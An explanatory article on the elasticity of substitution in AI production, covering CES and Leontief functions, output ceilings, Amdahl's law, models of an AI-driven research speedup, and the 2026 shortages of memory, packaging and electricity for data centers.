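# Elasticity of substitution and input bottlenecks in AI production

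## What does the elasticity of substitution measure, and what are the inputs to AI?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another without losing output. It ranges from zero, where no replacement is possible, to infinity, where either input can fully replace the other.

AI production uses chips, memory, electricity, data, algorithms and the work of researchers. A company can seldom expand all of these at the same rate, so it matters whether more of one can make up for a lack of another. If it can't, the scarce input is a bottleneck, which means it limits output so strongly that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Much of the interest in σ among people who study AI comes from the scenario of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster while the stock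 of hardware stays fixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this scenario plausible if σ between research labor and the computation used for experiments is above one, and implausible if it is below one.

### A team with researchers and chips

Suppose an AI team with 10 researchers and 1,000 chips produces 100 units of research a year. A production function is a formula for the output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. Here it is Y = F(K, L), where Y is research output, K is the number of chips and L is the number of researchers. The marginal product of chips is the extra output from one more chip when the number of researchers stays at ten. It usually falls as the team adds chips without adding researchers.

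Other mixes of the two inputs may also produce 100 units, perhaps 8 researchers with 1,250 chips. The curve through all such mixes is an isoquant. Its slope at any point is the number of chips needed to replace one researcher, which equals the marginal product of researchers divided by the marginal product of chips. Returns to scale instead describe how output changes when both inputs grow in the same proportion. If 20 researchers with 2,000 chips produce exactly 200 units, returns to scale are constant.

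As the team moves along the isoquant and replaces people with chips, each further researcher usually takes more chips to replace. How fast this exchange rate worsens is what σ captures:

σ = (percentage change in K/L) ÷ (percentage change in MP_L/MP_K), with output held fixed

where MP stands for marginal product. In calculus the same definition reads σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(MP_L/MP_K). With a high σ the team can change its mix a great deal before the exchange rate moves much, and the isoquant is nearly straight. With a low σ the isoquant bends sharply. Since both parts of the fraction are percentages, σ has no units, and the textbook *Agricultural Production Economics* gives this as a reason for using it: one can compare very different pairs of inputs on one scale. The measure is also symmetric, so the σ of chips for researchers is the σ of researchers for chips.

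In a competitive market, a firm buys inputs until the ratio of their marginal products equals the ratio of their prices, so σ can be inferred from how the firm's spending responds to price changes. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of chips. At σ = 0.5, the firm raises its chips per researcher by about 5 percent, which is too little to offset the price change, so spending on chips falls relative to spending on wages. At σ = 2, it raises chips per researcher by about 20 percent, and relative spending on chips rises. At σ = 1, it raises chips per researcher by about 10 percent, and relative spending stays the same.

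Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Gross complements can still partly replace each other. When wages rise, a team with σ = 0.5 replaces some researchers with chips, though less easily than a team with σ = 2 would.

### The CES function and its special cases

Along most conceivable isoquants σ changes from point to point. The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, assumes that it does not:

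Y = A [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A stands for overall productivity, α is a weight between zero and one, and the exponent ρ (rho) determines σ. Taking the two marginal products and dividing one by the other gives

MP_L/MP_K = ((1 − α)/α) × (K/L)^(1 − ρ)

so a one percent rise in chips per researcher raises the ratio of marginal products by 1 − ρ percent. The definition of σ is the inverse of that relation, hence σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Some texts put a minus sign before ρ in the function and so arrive at σ = 1/(1 + ρ), a frequent cause of confusion when one compares papers.

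At ρ = 1, the function is a weighted sum, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A K^α L^(1 − α), with σ = 1, where more of one input always raises output, but with diminishing returns. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the Leontief function, with σ = 0, where inputs work only in fixed proportions and the scarcest one determines output.

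The table below shows how the team's output changes when its chips increase from 1,000 to 10,000 and the number of researchers stays at ten. Each input is expressed relative to its starting amount and has a weight of one half, so every row starts at 100 units.

| Function | σ | ρ | Output with ten times the chips | Output elasticity of chips at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 1 | 550 | 0.91 |
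| CES | 2 | 0.5 | 433 | 0.76 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 0 | 316 | 0.50 |
| CES | 0.5 | −1 | 182 | 0.09 |
| Leontief | 0 | minus infinity | 100 | 0 |

In the Leontief row, the team needs exactly 100 chips per researcher, so the 9,000 new chips go unused. With equal weights, having ten times as many researchers and the same 1,000 chips would give the same figures. For any σ below one, output stays below a ceiling no matter how many chips the team adds.

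The elasticity affects output much more when the increase in chips is large. If the team had only doubled its chips, output would have been 150 units with perfect substitutes, 141 with Cobb–Douglas and 133 at σ = 0.5. These results would be hard to distinguish in noisy data. With a tenfold increase, output ranges from 550 units with perfect substitutes to 182 at σ = 0.5.

### Output elasticity is a different quantity

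The last column of the table shows the output elasticity of chips, which is the percentage rise in output from a 1% increase in chips with other inputs held fixed. Discussions of AI often confuse it with σ. Before the team bought its new chips, this elasticity was 0.5 in every row except the Leontief one, regardless of σ. A researcher who measured it then would have learned how much a few more chips help, but almost nothing about what happens when chips become abundant. That depends on σ, which determines how the output elasticity changes as the mix of inputs changes. When one input grows relative to the others, its output elasticity rises if σ is greater than one and falls if σ is less than one.

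The output elasticity stays constant only in the Cobb–Douglas function, where it equals the exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for research. It takes research effort to be C^γ P^(1 − γ), where C is cognitive labor, meaning research work by people or by AI systems that can replace them, and P is the other inputs. It sets γ at 0.7 because labor accounted for around 70 percent of spending on research and development, according to data from the US National Science Foundation. This 0.7 is an output elasticity. The calculation also has a σ of one, which follows from the choice of function and not from the spending data.

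The value of σ hardly matters for a small increase in cognitive labor, but it matters a great deal for a large one. Under Cobb–Douglas, a hundredfold increase in C, with P fixed, multiplies research effort by about 25. Under a CES function with the same initial output elasticity of 0.7, the same increase multiplies it by about 3.3 if σ is 0.5 and about 53 if σ is 2. The spending share may therefore describe present conditions accurately and still be a poor guide to a world with a hundred times the cognitive labor.

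### Where the theory came from

The British economist John Hicks introduced σ to work out whether the share of national income going to capital or labor rises or falls when its supply grows. In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his book *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) found that the share rises if σ is greater than one. He used σ to measure how easily the factor whose supply changes can replace the others. Joan Robinson arrived at the concept independently in 1933. According to *The Elasticity of Substitution*, an essay on the HET Website about the measure's history and mathematics, she thought it captured the real meaning of the old assumption of diminishing marginal productivity, which is that one factor can replace another only to a limited extent.

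Hicks thought substitution could take three forms. Production can shift towards goods that need less of the scarce factor, firms can adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable, and the change in prices can prompt a search for new methods. Similarly, an AI company short of chips can turn to projects that need less computation, adopt published techniques that save it, or look for new ones. The search for new methods takes time and may fail, so a σ measured over a few months may differ from one measured over a decade. Hicks thought one could not really separate substitution from invention.

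Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published their production function in 1928, though Knut Wicksell had anticipated it. The fixed-proportions function is named after Wassily Leontief. *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001) recounts that in 1932, newly arrived at Harvard, he began to build a table of the flows of goods between American industries. This was the start of input–output analysis, in which each industry needs set amounts of other industries' products for every unit it makes. Leontief published articles on it in 1936 and 1937 and a monograph in 1941. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES function to economics in their 1961 paper "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". It had an immediate and substantial effect on research, according to Biddle (2020) in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*.

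Robinson later turned against the way economists used production functions, complaining in 1953 that students learn to write output as a function of labor and capital without asking what units to measure capital in. Her objection about units also has some force for compute.

### Three linked stages of AI production

It helps to think of AI companies as turning chips and researchers into better AI in three linked stages, and σ may differ at each.

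Chips, memory and electricity are the inputs to compute, the amount of calculation a company can carry out. At this stage, σ describes whether, for example, extra chips can make up for a shortage of electricity.

Compute, data and algorithms then yield a trained model. Training compute is the computation used to train a model that is released. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles algorithmic efficiency. Modelers often multiply the quality of algorithms by the quantity of compute and call the product effective compute, as Whitfill and Wu do for the compute used to run finished models. This assumes σ = 1, because doubling either factor always makes up for halving the other. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the reality is more complicated, since algorithms that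 suited GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, might be bad for the far larger GPT-4.

Better algorithms are the output of the remaining stage, research. Its inputs are cognitive labor and experimental compute, the computation used to test research ideas, which some papers call research compute. Whitfill and Wu write the speed at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where A is now the quality of algorithms, K experimental compute and L cognitive labor. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent φ reflects whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, at most one, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. F is a CES function, and σ sits inside it. Research can therefore slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with substitution: a low λ hurts even when labor and compute replace each other perfectly.

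Splitting production into stages also avoids a mathematical difficulty. With more than two inputs, economists have several definitions of σ, and according to HET Website, the same pair can count as substitutes under Michio Morishima's 1967 definition and as complements under Roy Allen's 1938 definition. The ordinary CES function with many inputs gives every pair the same σ, which would make electricity as good a replacement for chips as for researchers. Modelers avoid this by nesting CES functions. One combines hardware and power into compute, and a second, with its own σ, combines compute with labor.

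The stages form a loop. Better algorithms improve the next model. Once AI systems can do research, better algorithms also increase the supply of cognitive labor, because the same chips can run more copies of these systems. Inference compute for research is the computation AI systems use while doing research. Whitfill and Wu add the number of AI copies to the number of human researchers, which assumes that the two are perfect substitutes.

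Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this kind of addition because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. On a task that AI can perform, human and AI work do add up, so σ is infinite. Across tasks, the calibration sets σ at 0.61, so extra work on some tasks compensates poorly for a lack of work on others. Tadepalli states that compute in this model means only inference compute, and that the model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so the 0.61 does not measure how well research labor can replace experiments.

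Even the choice of unit affects the answer to that question, much as Robinson warned. In one version of their model, Whitfill and Wu measure experimental compute as a raw quantity of calculation. In another, they divide it by training compute to get the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company's training compute grows as fast as its experimental compute, the first measure rises while the second stays the same. The two versions give conflicting estimates of σ.

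## When does a scarce input limit output, however plentiful the others are?

When σ is below one, a scarce input caps output, but the cap may be twice present output or a thousand times it, depending on σ and on how much that input matters at the start.

### The ceiling

Take the CES function without its productivity factor, Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), hold K fixed and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger, so the labor term inside the bracket shrinks towards zero. Only αK^ρ remains, and output approaches

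Y_max = α^(1/ρ) × K

More labor brings output closer to this ceiling but never past it. The ceiling rises in proportion to K. If ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit as L increases, and so does output. Output also has no ceiling at ρ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, so an input can be essential, meaning that output is zero without it, and still set no upper limit. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution in AI research conflict. One is well above 1, which implies no ceiling. The other is close to 0, which implies that research can hardly speed up without more large experiments.

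The table below gives output relative to its starting level when K stays fixed and α is 0.5. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
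| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, treats such ceilings as limits on how fast AI software can improve when compute is fixed.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Moving σ from 0.71 to 0.91, a difference few economic studies could establish with confidence, raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 1,000 times the original output. The labor needed to approach the ceiling varies even more. Reaching half the ceiling takes 17 times the original labor at ρ = −0.4, about 14,000 times at ρ = −0.2, and about 280 billion times at ρ = −0.1. When σ is just below one, the ceiling exists but has little practical meaning, and diminishing returns matter far more.

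Small changes in the mix of inputs provide almost no evidence about the ceiling on output. Forethought points out that empirical studies often cover settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and calls it "heroic" to extrapolate from them over several orders of magnitude. Calculating a ceiling also requires assuming that σ stays the same across the whole range. If σ rose above one once labor became extremely abundant, there might be no ceiling.

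### How much the scarce input matters at the start

The ceiling also depends on the weight α. At ρ = −0.4, it is about 2.8 if α is 2/3, 5.7 if α is 0.5 and 20 if α is 0.3. The more weight the scarce input has, the less output can rise by adding more of the others. The ceiling differs by a factor of seven across these weights even though ρ is the same, but Forethought describes α as less important than ρ for its purposes and uses 0.5 throughout.

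When both inputs start at 1, α equals the output elasticity of K, and in a competitive market it also equals K's share of spending. This gives a version of the formula that works in any units. If s is the scarce input's present share of spending, then

ceiling ÷ present output = (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

for σ below one. One can try it on the ordinary economy with figures from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study by two Stanford economists of how automation has contributed to American growth. Capital received on average 35 percent of income in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that argues for a mean σ of 0.3 between capital and labor, a study that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and another that finds 0.5 to 0.7. With capital fixed and labor unlimited, output could rise to 1.6 times its present level at σ = 0.3, 2.9 times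 at 0.5 and about 12 times at 0.7. Published estimates for the same economy thus leave the ceiling uncertain by a factor of seven, before anyone asks whether they apply to AI.

### Spending shifts towards the scarce input

As labor becomes plentiful, its price falls. Multiplying the ratio of marginal products by the ratio of quantities gives relative spending in a competitive market:

(spending on K) ÷ (spending on L) = (α/(1 − α)) × (K/L)^ρ

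Suppose again that ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, and that labor grows tenfold while the supply of chips stays fixed. Wages relative to the price of chips fall to about one twenty-fifth of their former level. This outweighs the tenfold rise in labor, so the share of spending that goes to chips rises from 50 to 72 percent. That share reaches 86 percent with a hundred times the original labor and 94 percent with a thousand times.

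These income shares are also output elasticities. With a thousand times the labor, 1 percent more labor raises output by only 0.06 percent, while 1 percent more chips raises it by 0.94 percent. The owners of chips, the scarce input, receive most of the income because adding chips raises output most.

Jones and Tonetti look for this pattern in the spread of computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become far cheaper. If computing were a gross substitute for the rest of production, its share of income should have grown. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive,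 because someone must still decide which hypothesis to test.

The falling share is consistent with a σ below one but is not a measure of σ, because new uses for computers push the share up while cheaper computing pushes it down. The data show only the net result, which changed direction around 2000. At the present share, and with a σ of 0.5, output would rise by about 3 percent if computing became unlimited and firms used it only for the same tasks as today.

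When there are more than two inputs, adding more of the scarcest one soon makes another the main constraint. Suppose a team uses chips, electricity and researchers with equal weights and a common σ of 0.5, and has 1 unit of chips, 4 of electricity and 10 of researchers. Its output is 3/(1/1 + 1/4 + 1/10), or 2.2, and chips account for 74 percent of spending. Increasing chips to 10 units triples output to 6.7. Doubling chips from 10 to 20 adds only 12.5 percent, because electricity now accounts for most of the spending. Doubling electricity instead would add 38 percent.

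A team that extrapolated from the first increase in chips would greatly overestimate the gain from the next. Jones and Tonetti call this general pattern "weak links." In the unweighted CES function, if every task except one were available in infinite amounts, output would equal the amount of the remaining task. If the others were plentiful but finite, output would be lower.

### Amdahl's law

Computer science has its own version of the ceiling. In a four-page paper of 1967 on parallel processors, Gene Amdahl considered a program of which only a part can run on many processors at once. If that part takes a fraction p of the original running time, N processors make the whole program faster by a factor of

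S(N) = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

A program that takes 100 seconds, 90 of which can be split up, takes 19 seconds on ten processors and 10.9 seconds on a hundred. It always takes at least 10 seconds because the rest of the work cannot be split up. The speedup therefore cannot exceed 10, or 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the work that can be split up. *AI's most important number has never been measured* expresses the same limit as 1/f, where f is the fraction of work that cannot go any faster.

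This is exactly the CES function with ρ = −1, where the inputs are the speeds of the two stages. K is the speed of the serial stage, which stays at 1, L is the speed of the parallel stage, which rises to N, and α is 1 − p. The CES function is then 1/((1 − p) + p/N), and its ceiling α^(1/ρ) is 1/(1 − p). The value of ρ is −1 because the times of successive stages add up and speed is the inverse of time. Hence σ = 0.5 for any job that consists of fixed steps done one after another. If the stages instead run at the same time, as on an assembly line where each station has its own equipment, the slowest station limits the speed of the whole line and the function is Leontief.

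Since the inputs are speeds, one still needs to know how much adding workers speeds up a stage. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, adapts Amdahl's formula to this question. AI agents replace processors in the formula, and the fraction of a task that is new and needs human thought replaces the serial part. The paper also draws on Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project increases the need for communication roughly with the square of their number. More labor can then slow a project down, whereas in a CES function more of an input never reduces output.

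Amdahl's limit applies to a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law of 1988 as the counterpoint, since people with more processors may tackle larger problems in the same time. If a job on 100 processors spends 10 percent of its time on serial work and 90 percent on parallel work, a single processor would take 90.1 times as long. The formula for this speedup is (1 − p) + pN, where p is the parallel share of the time and N is the number of processors. It has the form of a CES function with ρ = 1 and has no ceiling. Both laws are correct about the same machines. Extra processors run into a ceiling if one measures the time to finish a given job, but not if one measures the amount of work done in a given time.

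### The ceiling depends on how output is measured

σ describes movement along an isoquant, so it does not depend on which output numbers economists attach to the isoquants. If they report the square of output instead, input mixes that gave equal output still do, and the exchange rate between the inputs, σ and relative spending all stay the same.

The ceiling does change with the scale used to measure output. At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, it is 5.7 times present output on the original scale but 32 times on the squared scale, the same as the original-scale ceiling at ρ = −0.2. A 32-fold ceiling could therefore mean that σ is 0.71 or 0.83, depending on the scale. Some changes of scale remove the ceiling. A system's accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100 percent, but its number of correct answers per mistake can rise without limit.

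Research and the capability of AI systems have no natural unit, unlike steel or wheat, which can be measured in tons. If λ, the exponent on research effort in Whitfill and Wu's equation, is 0.5, a ceiling of 5.7 on effort means a ceiling of 2.4 on the speed at which algorithms improve, with σ unchanged. A judgment about how fast progress could possibly go is therefore not enough to determine σ, because the maximum speed also depends on λ and the weight on the scarce input.

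A scarce input can also limit how fast a producer works without limiting what it eventually achieves. The essay *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* objects that the CES function is static, since it shows how inputs combine within one period but not how accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive later. A laboratory at its maximum speed still accumulates results. If some of those results let it run more experiments on the same chips, K effectively grows and the ceiling on speed rises. The essay therefore recommends placing the CES function inside a model of how ideas accumulate, as Whitfill and Wu do.

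### Substitution is easier in the long run

Over short periods, producers have to work with the equipment and methods they already have. Economists call a machine "putty-clay" if a firm can choose among many ratios of capital to labor before building it, but can run it at only one ratio afterward. When labor becomes cheaper, a firm with such machines can do little to use more of it until it replaces them with machines that need more labor. σ is therefore higher over a decade than over a year.

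Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, extends this idea from machines to methods of production. Each method is an idea that suits a particular mix of inputs. If K* and L* are the amounts that suit the current method and A* is its productivity, then

Y = [α(K/K*)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × K*^α (A*L*)^(1 − α)

with ρ below zero. When the actual inputs match the method, the bracket equals one, and output follows the Cobb–Douglas part on the right. When they do not, substitution is difficult and output falls short. In the long run people discover methods that suit the new mix, and K* and L* change.

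With ten times its original chips, its old method and a σ of 0.5, the team of ten researchers produces 182 units, up from 100. If it finds a method that suits 1,000 chips per researcher but is otherwise no better than the old one, it produces 316 units, as in the Cobb–Douglas case. An economist who observed the team before the discovery would conclude that more chips could not raise its output above 200 units.

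Jones also offers a reason why the long-run σ might be exactly one. In his model, each method is Leontief, and research consists of drawing new methods at random. Jones assumes that a method's capital productivity and labor productivity are independent and follow Pareto distributions, in which very good draws are rare but each doubling in quality reduces the odds by the same factor. The best available methods then form a curve that approaches a Cobb–Douglas function as the number of methods grows. In a simulation with 300 methods, the curve's output elasticity of capital was 0.336, compared with a theoretical value of one third. The published version of the argument is Jones (2005), *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*.

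This explains how long-run σ could equal one, but it does not measure σ. Jones wanted a long-run Cobb–Douglas function because standard theory requires it for steady growth while equipment keeps getting cheaper, and the Pareto assumption produces that function. His data suggest that the long run can be very long. Between 1960 and 1996, capital's share of income fell from 41 to 22 percent in the American motor vehicle industry and rose from 25 to 42 percent in agriculture. Under Cobb–Douglas, both shares would have stayed constant. Jones also notes that estimates of σ near one typically come from studies that ignore technological change, which biases the estimates towards one.

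Other models support the general direction without requiring σ to equal one. *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015) lets firms choose their technology but makes it costly to change. The range of available technologies then determines the long-run σ, while the costs keep σ low in the short run. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how AI changes the organization of jobs. In this model, economy-wide substitution comes from changes in the composition of production across firms, but the economy-wide σ is still assumed to be below one.

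In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ between tasks is 0.3, but capital and labor replace each other more easily than that because firms can automate more tasks when machines become cheap enough. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Machines would still have improved at those tasks, but the tasks that had not been automated would have limited output.

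How long reorganization takes therefore matters as much as the short-run σ. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers might find methods suited to abundant cognitive labor within days or weeks, whereas people needed years or decades. This is plausible for methods they can work out by reasoning alone. If they have to test new methods in large experiments, the search needs scarce compute, and adding researchers may not shorten it much.

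## Are chips, memory and electricity used in fixed proportions?

A finished data center uses chips, memory and electricity in nearly fixed proportions, because engineers set those proportions when they designed the equipment. Given months or years, companies can redesign both equipment and models to need less of whatever is scarce, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is higher in the long run. The shortages of 2026 show both the nearly fixed proportions in the short run and the redesign over time.

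### A data center as a Leontief function

An accelerator is a processor built for the calculations that AI models require, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Next to it sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Joining the two takes a manufacturing step known as advanced packaging. The main supplier is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, with a process it calls CoWoS. The finished accelerator then needs electricity. With fixed proportions, the number of accelerators in operation is

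N = min(D, H/h, G, E/e)

where D is the number of processors, H the supply of HBM, h the HBM in each accelerator, G the number of packages that factories can assemble, E the electricity supply and e the electricity each accelerator needs. The smallest of the four terms determines N.

Nvidia's documentation for its DGX GB200 system, introduced in 2024, lists a power draw of about 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 accelerators, or 1.67 kilowatts each. If cooling and power conversion add a fifth, each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, and a one-gigawatt site can run 500,000 of them. If the owner has bought all 500,000 but the grid delivers only half a gigawatt, 250,000 stand idle. An additional megawatt would bring 500 of these into use, whereas buying more accelerators would not increase the site's computing capacity.

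The owner can do somewhat better by running every accelerator more slowly. As a rule of thumb, the part of a chip's power that varies with speed rises with the cube of speed, because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. Suppose 0.6 of each accelerator's 2 kilowatts is fixed and the other 1.4 varies this way. With only one kilowatt per accelerator, the variable part falls to 0.4 kilowatts and speed falls to 66 percent of its full level. All 500,000 accelerators then do the work of about 330,000 at full speed.

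In this simple model, σ between accelerators and electricity is 1 − 1.5f, where f is the fixed part's share of the power each accelerator draws. σ falls from 0.55 at full power, where f is 0.3, to 0.1 at half power, where f is 0.6, so extra accelerators can make up for a small shortage of electricity fairly well, but hardly at all for a large one.

Electricity can be difficult to get at all, but its price has little influence on this choice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a one-gigawatt "AI factory" at $50 billion. If the investment has to pay for itself in five years, leaving half the factory idle wastes $5 billion a year. Running that half would take 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year, so the owner could pay over $1,000 for each and still come out ahead. Industrial electricity ordinarily costs less than a tenth of that.

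### The shortages of 2026

Memory prices rose much faster than packaging prices. DRAM is the working memory of phones, personal computers and servers, and manufacturers stack the same kind of chip to make HBM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a common DRAM chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. According to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm cited in the article, third-quarter DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier. Shipments in the quarter rose by only about 4 percent.

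Prices then climbed more slowly. IT Home's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (October 21, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm TrendForce that DRAM contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, with a 20 percent rise expected in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a TrendForce forecast of a 10 to 15 percent fourth-quarter rise for conventional DRAM alone.

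Memory stayed scarce even as price growth slowed. On October 28, the Korean memory maker SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). In its results, SK hynix (2026) reported an 80 percent operating margin and predicted that the shortage would last through 2030. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. This forecast is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's plans to expand, unless it refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

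Packaging was also in short supply. On July 16, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By autumn, the company was reportedly considering a price rise of up to 20 percent, though it had not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that suppliers of manufacturing equipment took up to eight months to deliver, up from three to six months.

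Estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity differ widely. Tom's Hardware gives over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, which implies growth of 114 percent. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) gives over 130,000 and 200,000, which implies 54 percent. It is therefore uncertain how soon packaging will stop being scarce.

The shortage of electricity mostly caused delays. *The Week* described in October how a lack of gas turbines, grid constraints and slow permits held up projects worth billions of dollars. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-center capacity may materialize in the near term. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that the insurance broker Howden found data centers' demand for power had grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, while the American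 grid expanded by 2 percent a year. The "10x" compares these growth rates, not the amounts of power demanded and supplied.

### Which input is the bottleneck?

People in the industry disagree about which shortage matters most. In July 2026, Chuang named memory in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*. In October, Elon Musk told SpaceX investors that power, cooling and infrastructure constrained deployment more than chips did. That same week, Huang called power "one of the major bottlenecks", according to Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*, but he also expected the constraints on wafers, packaging, memory and optical components to last a couple more years.

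These views can all be right for different companies. One company may have a warehouse full of accelerators but still be waiting for a grid connection, while another may have a powered building but no memory. SpaceX planned to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027 so that neither would limit the roughly 13 gigawatts of computing it wanted online by the end of that year. If it succeeds, its bottleneck will be chips or memory. When σ is low, even a modest mismatch between delivery dates can shift the bottleneck from one input to another.

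Prices are an imperfect guide to which input is scarcest. The price of memory rose more than fivefold, while the reported increase for packaging was at most 20 percent. This does not necessarily mean that memory is scarcer, because TSMC allocates capacity among long-standing customers instead of raising its price until demand matches supply. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who wanted more than their original allocation could face costs up to 25 percent higher, which is a better indicator of scarcity than the ordinary price. Grid connections also depend on queues and permits, so a large shortage of them may barely change the price of electricity.

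The demand figures may also be too high. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at an event held by the news outlet Semafor that many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). But he thought supply still lagged behind demand in the short term, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

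How a shortage affects AI research depends partly on how companies divide the chips they get. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that the shortage was "constraining a lot of the deployment" of Google's models and constraining research "a little bit," because researchers need many chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale (Financial Express, *Supply chain issues 'a choke point' for AI development*). Google may have protected its experiments and let customers wait, so the milder effect on research does not show that researchers can easily do without chips.

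### Reading σ from a shortage

If memory becomes much more expensive relative to other inputs and companies still use almost as much of it with each accelerator, σ is low. For changes as large as those of 2026, one should divide logarithms instead of percentages:

σ = ln(factor by which memory per accelerator falls) ÷ ln(factor by which memory's relative price rises)

Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, an accelerator planned for the second half of 2027, may be an example of substitution away from memory. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports a change from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight. If each chip holds the same amount, memory per accelerator falls by a third, or a factor of 1.5. The DDR5 price rose by a factor of 5.5, so σ is 0.24 if other prices were unchanged.

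HBM is priced separately, however. TrendForce expected the average HBM price to rise 121 percent in 2027, according to *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* (2026), a Russian report. Using that figure, σ is 0.51. The report also relays a claim that most Rubin products will keep their twelve-chip stacks. If so, memory per accelerator does not change for those products, and σ is zero.

All three readings are below one, but several other things were happening to prices and quantities at the same time:

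- **Slow factory construction.** DRAM shipments grew little while prices soared because manufacturers could not quickly build more capacity. That shows that supply responds slowly to price, and reveals nothing about how well buyers can replace memory. Some memory also moved from consumer devices to servers: shipments of phones and personal computers fell about 20 percent. Data centers could thus keep their usual proportions even though total supply barely grew.
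- **Long contracts.** Almost half of the memory bought falls under price limits in long-term contracts, according to TrendForce figures in MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026). If contracts had held half of purchases at the old price, the average price would have risen 3.3-fold instead of 5.5-fold, and the first reading of σ would be 0.34. The price of the next unit is the better measure, but a company that has already committed to a quantity may not be able to respond to it.
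- **Hoarding.** Makers of personal computers kept increasing their DRAM purchases because they expected a shortage in 2027, as MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026) reports. Purchases then exceed use, and an economist who sees only purchases will underestimate how far buyers have economized.
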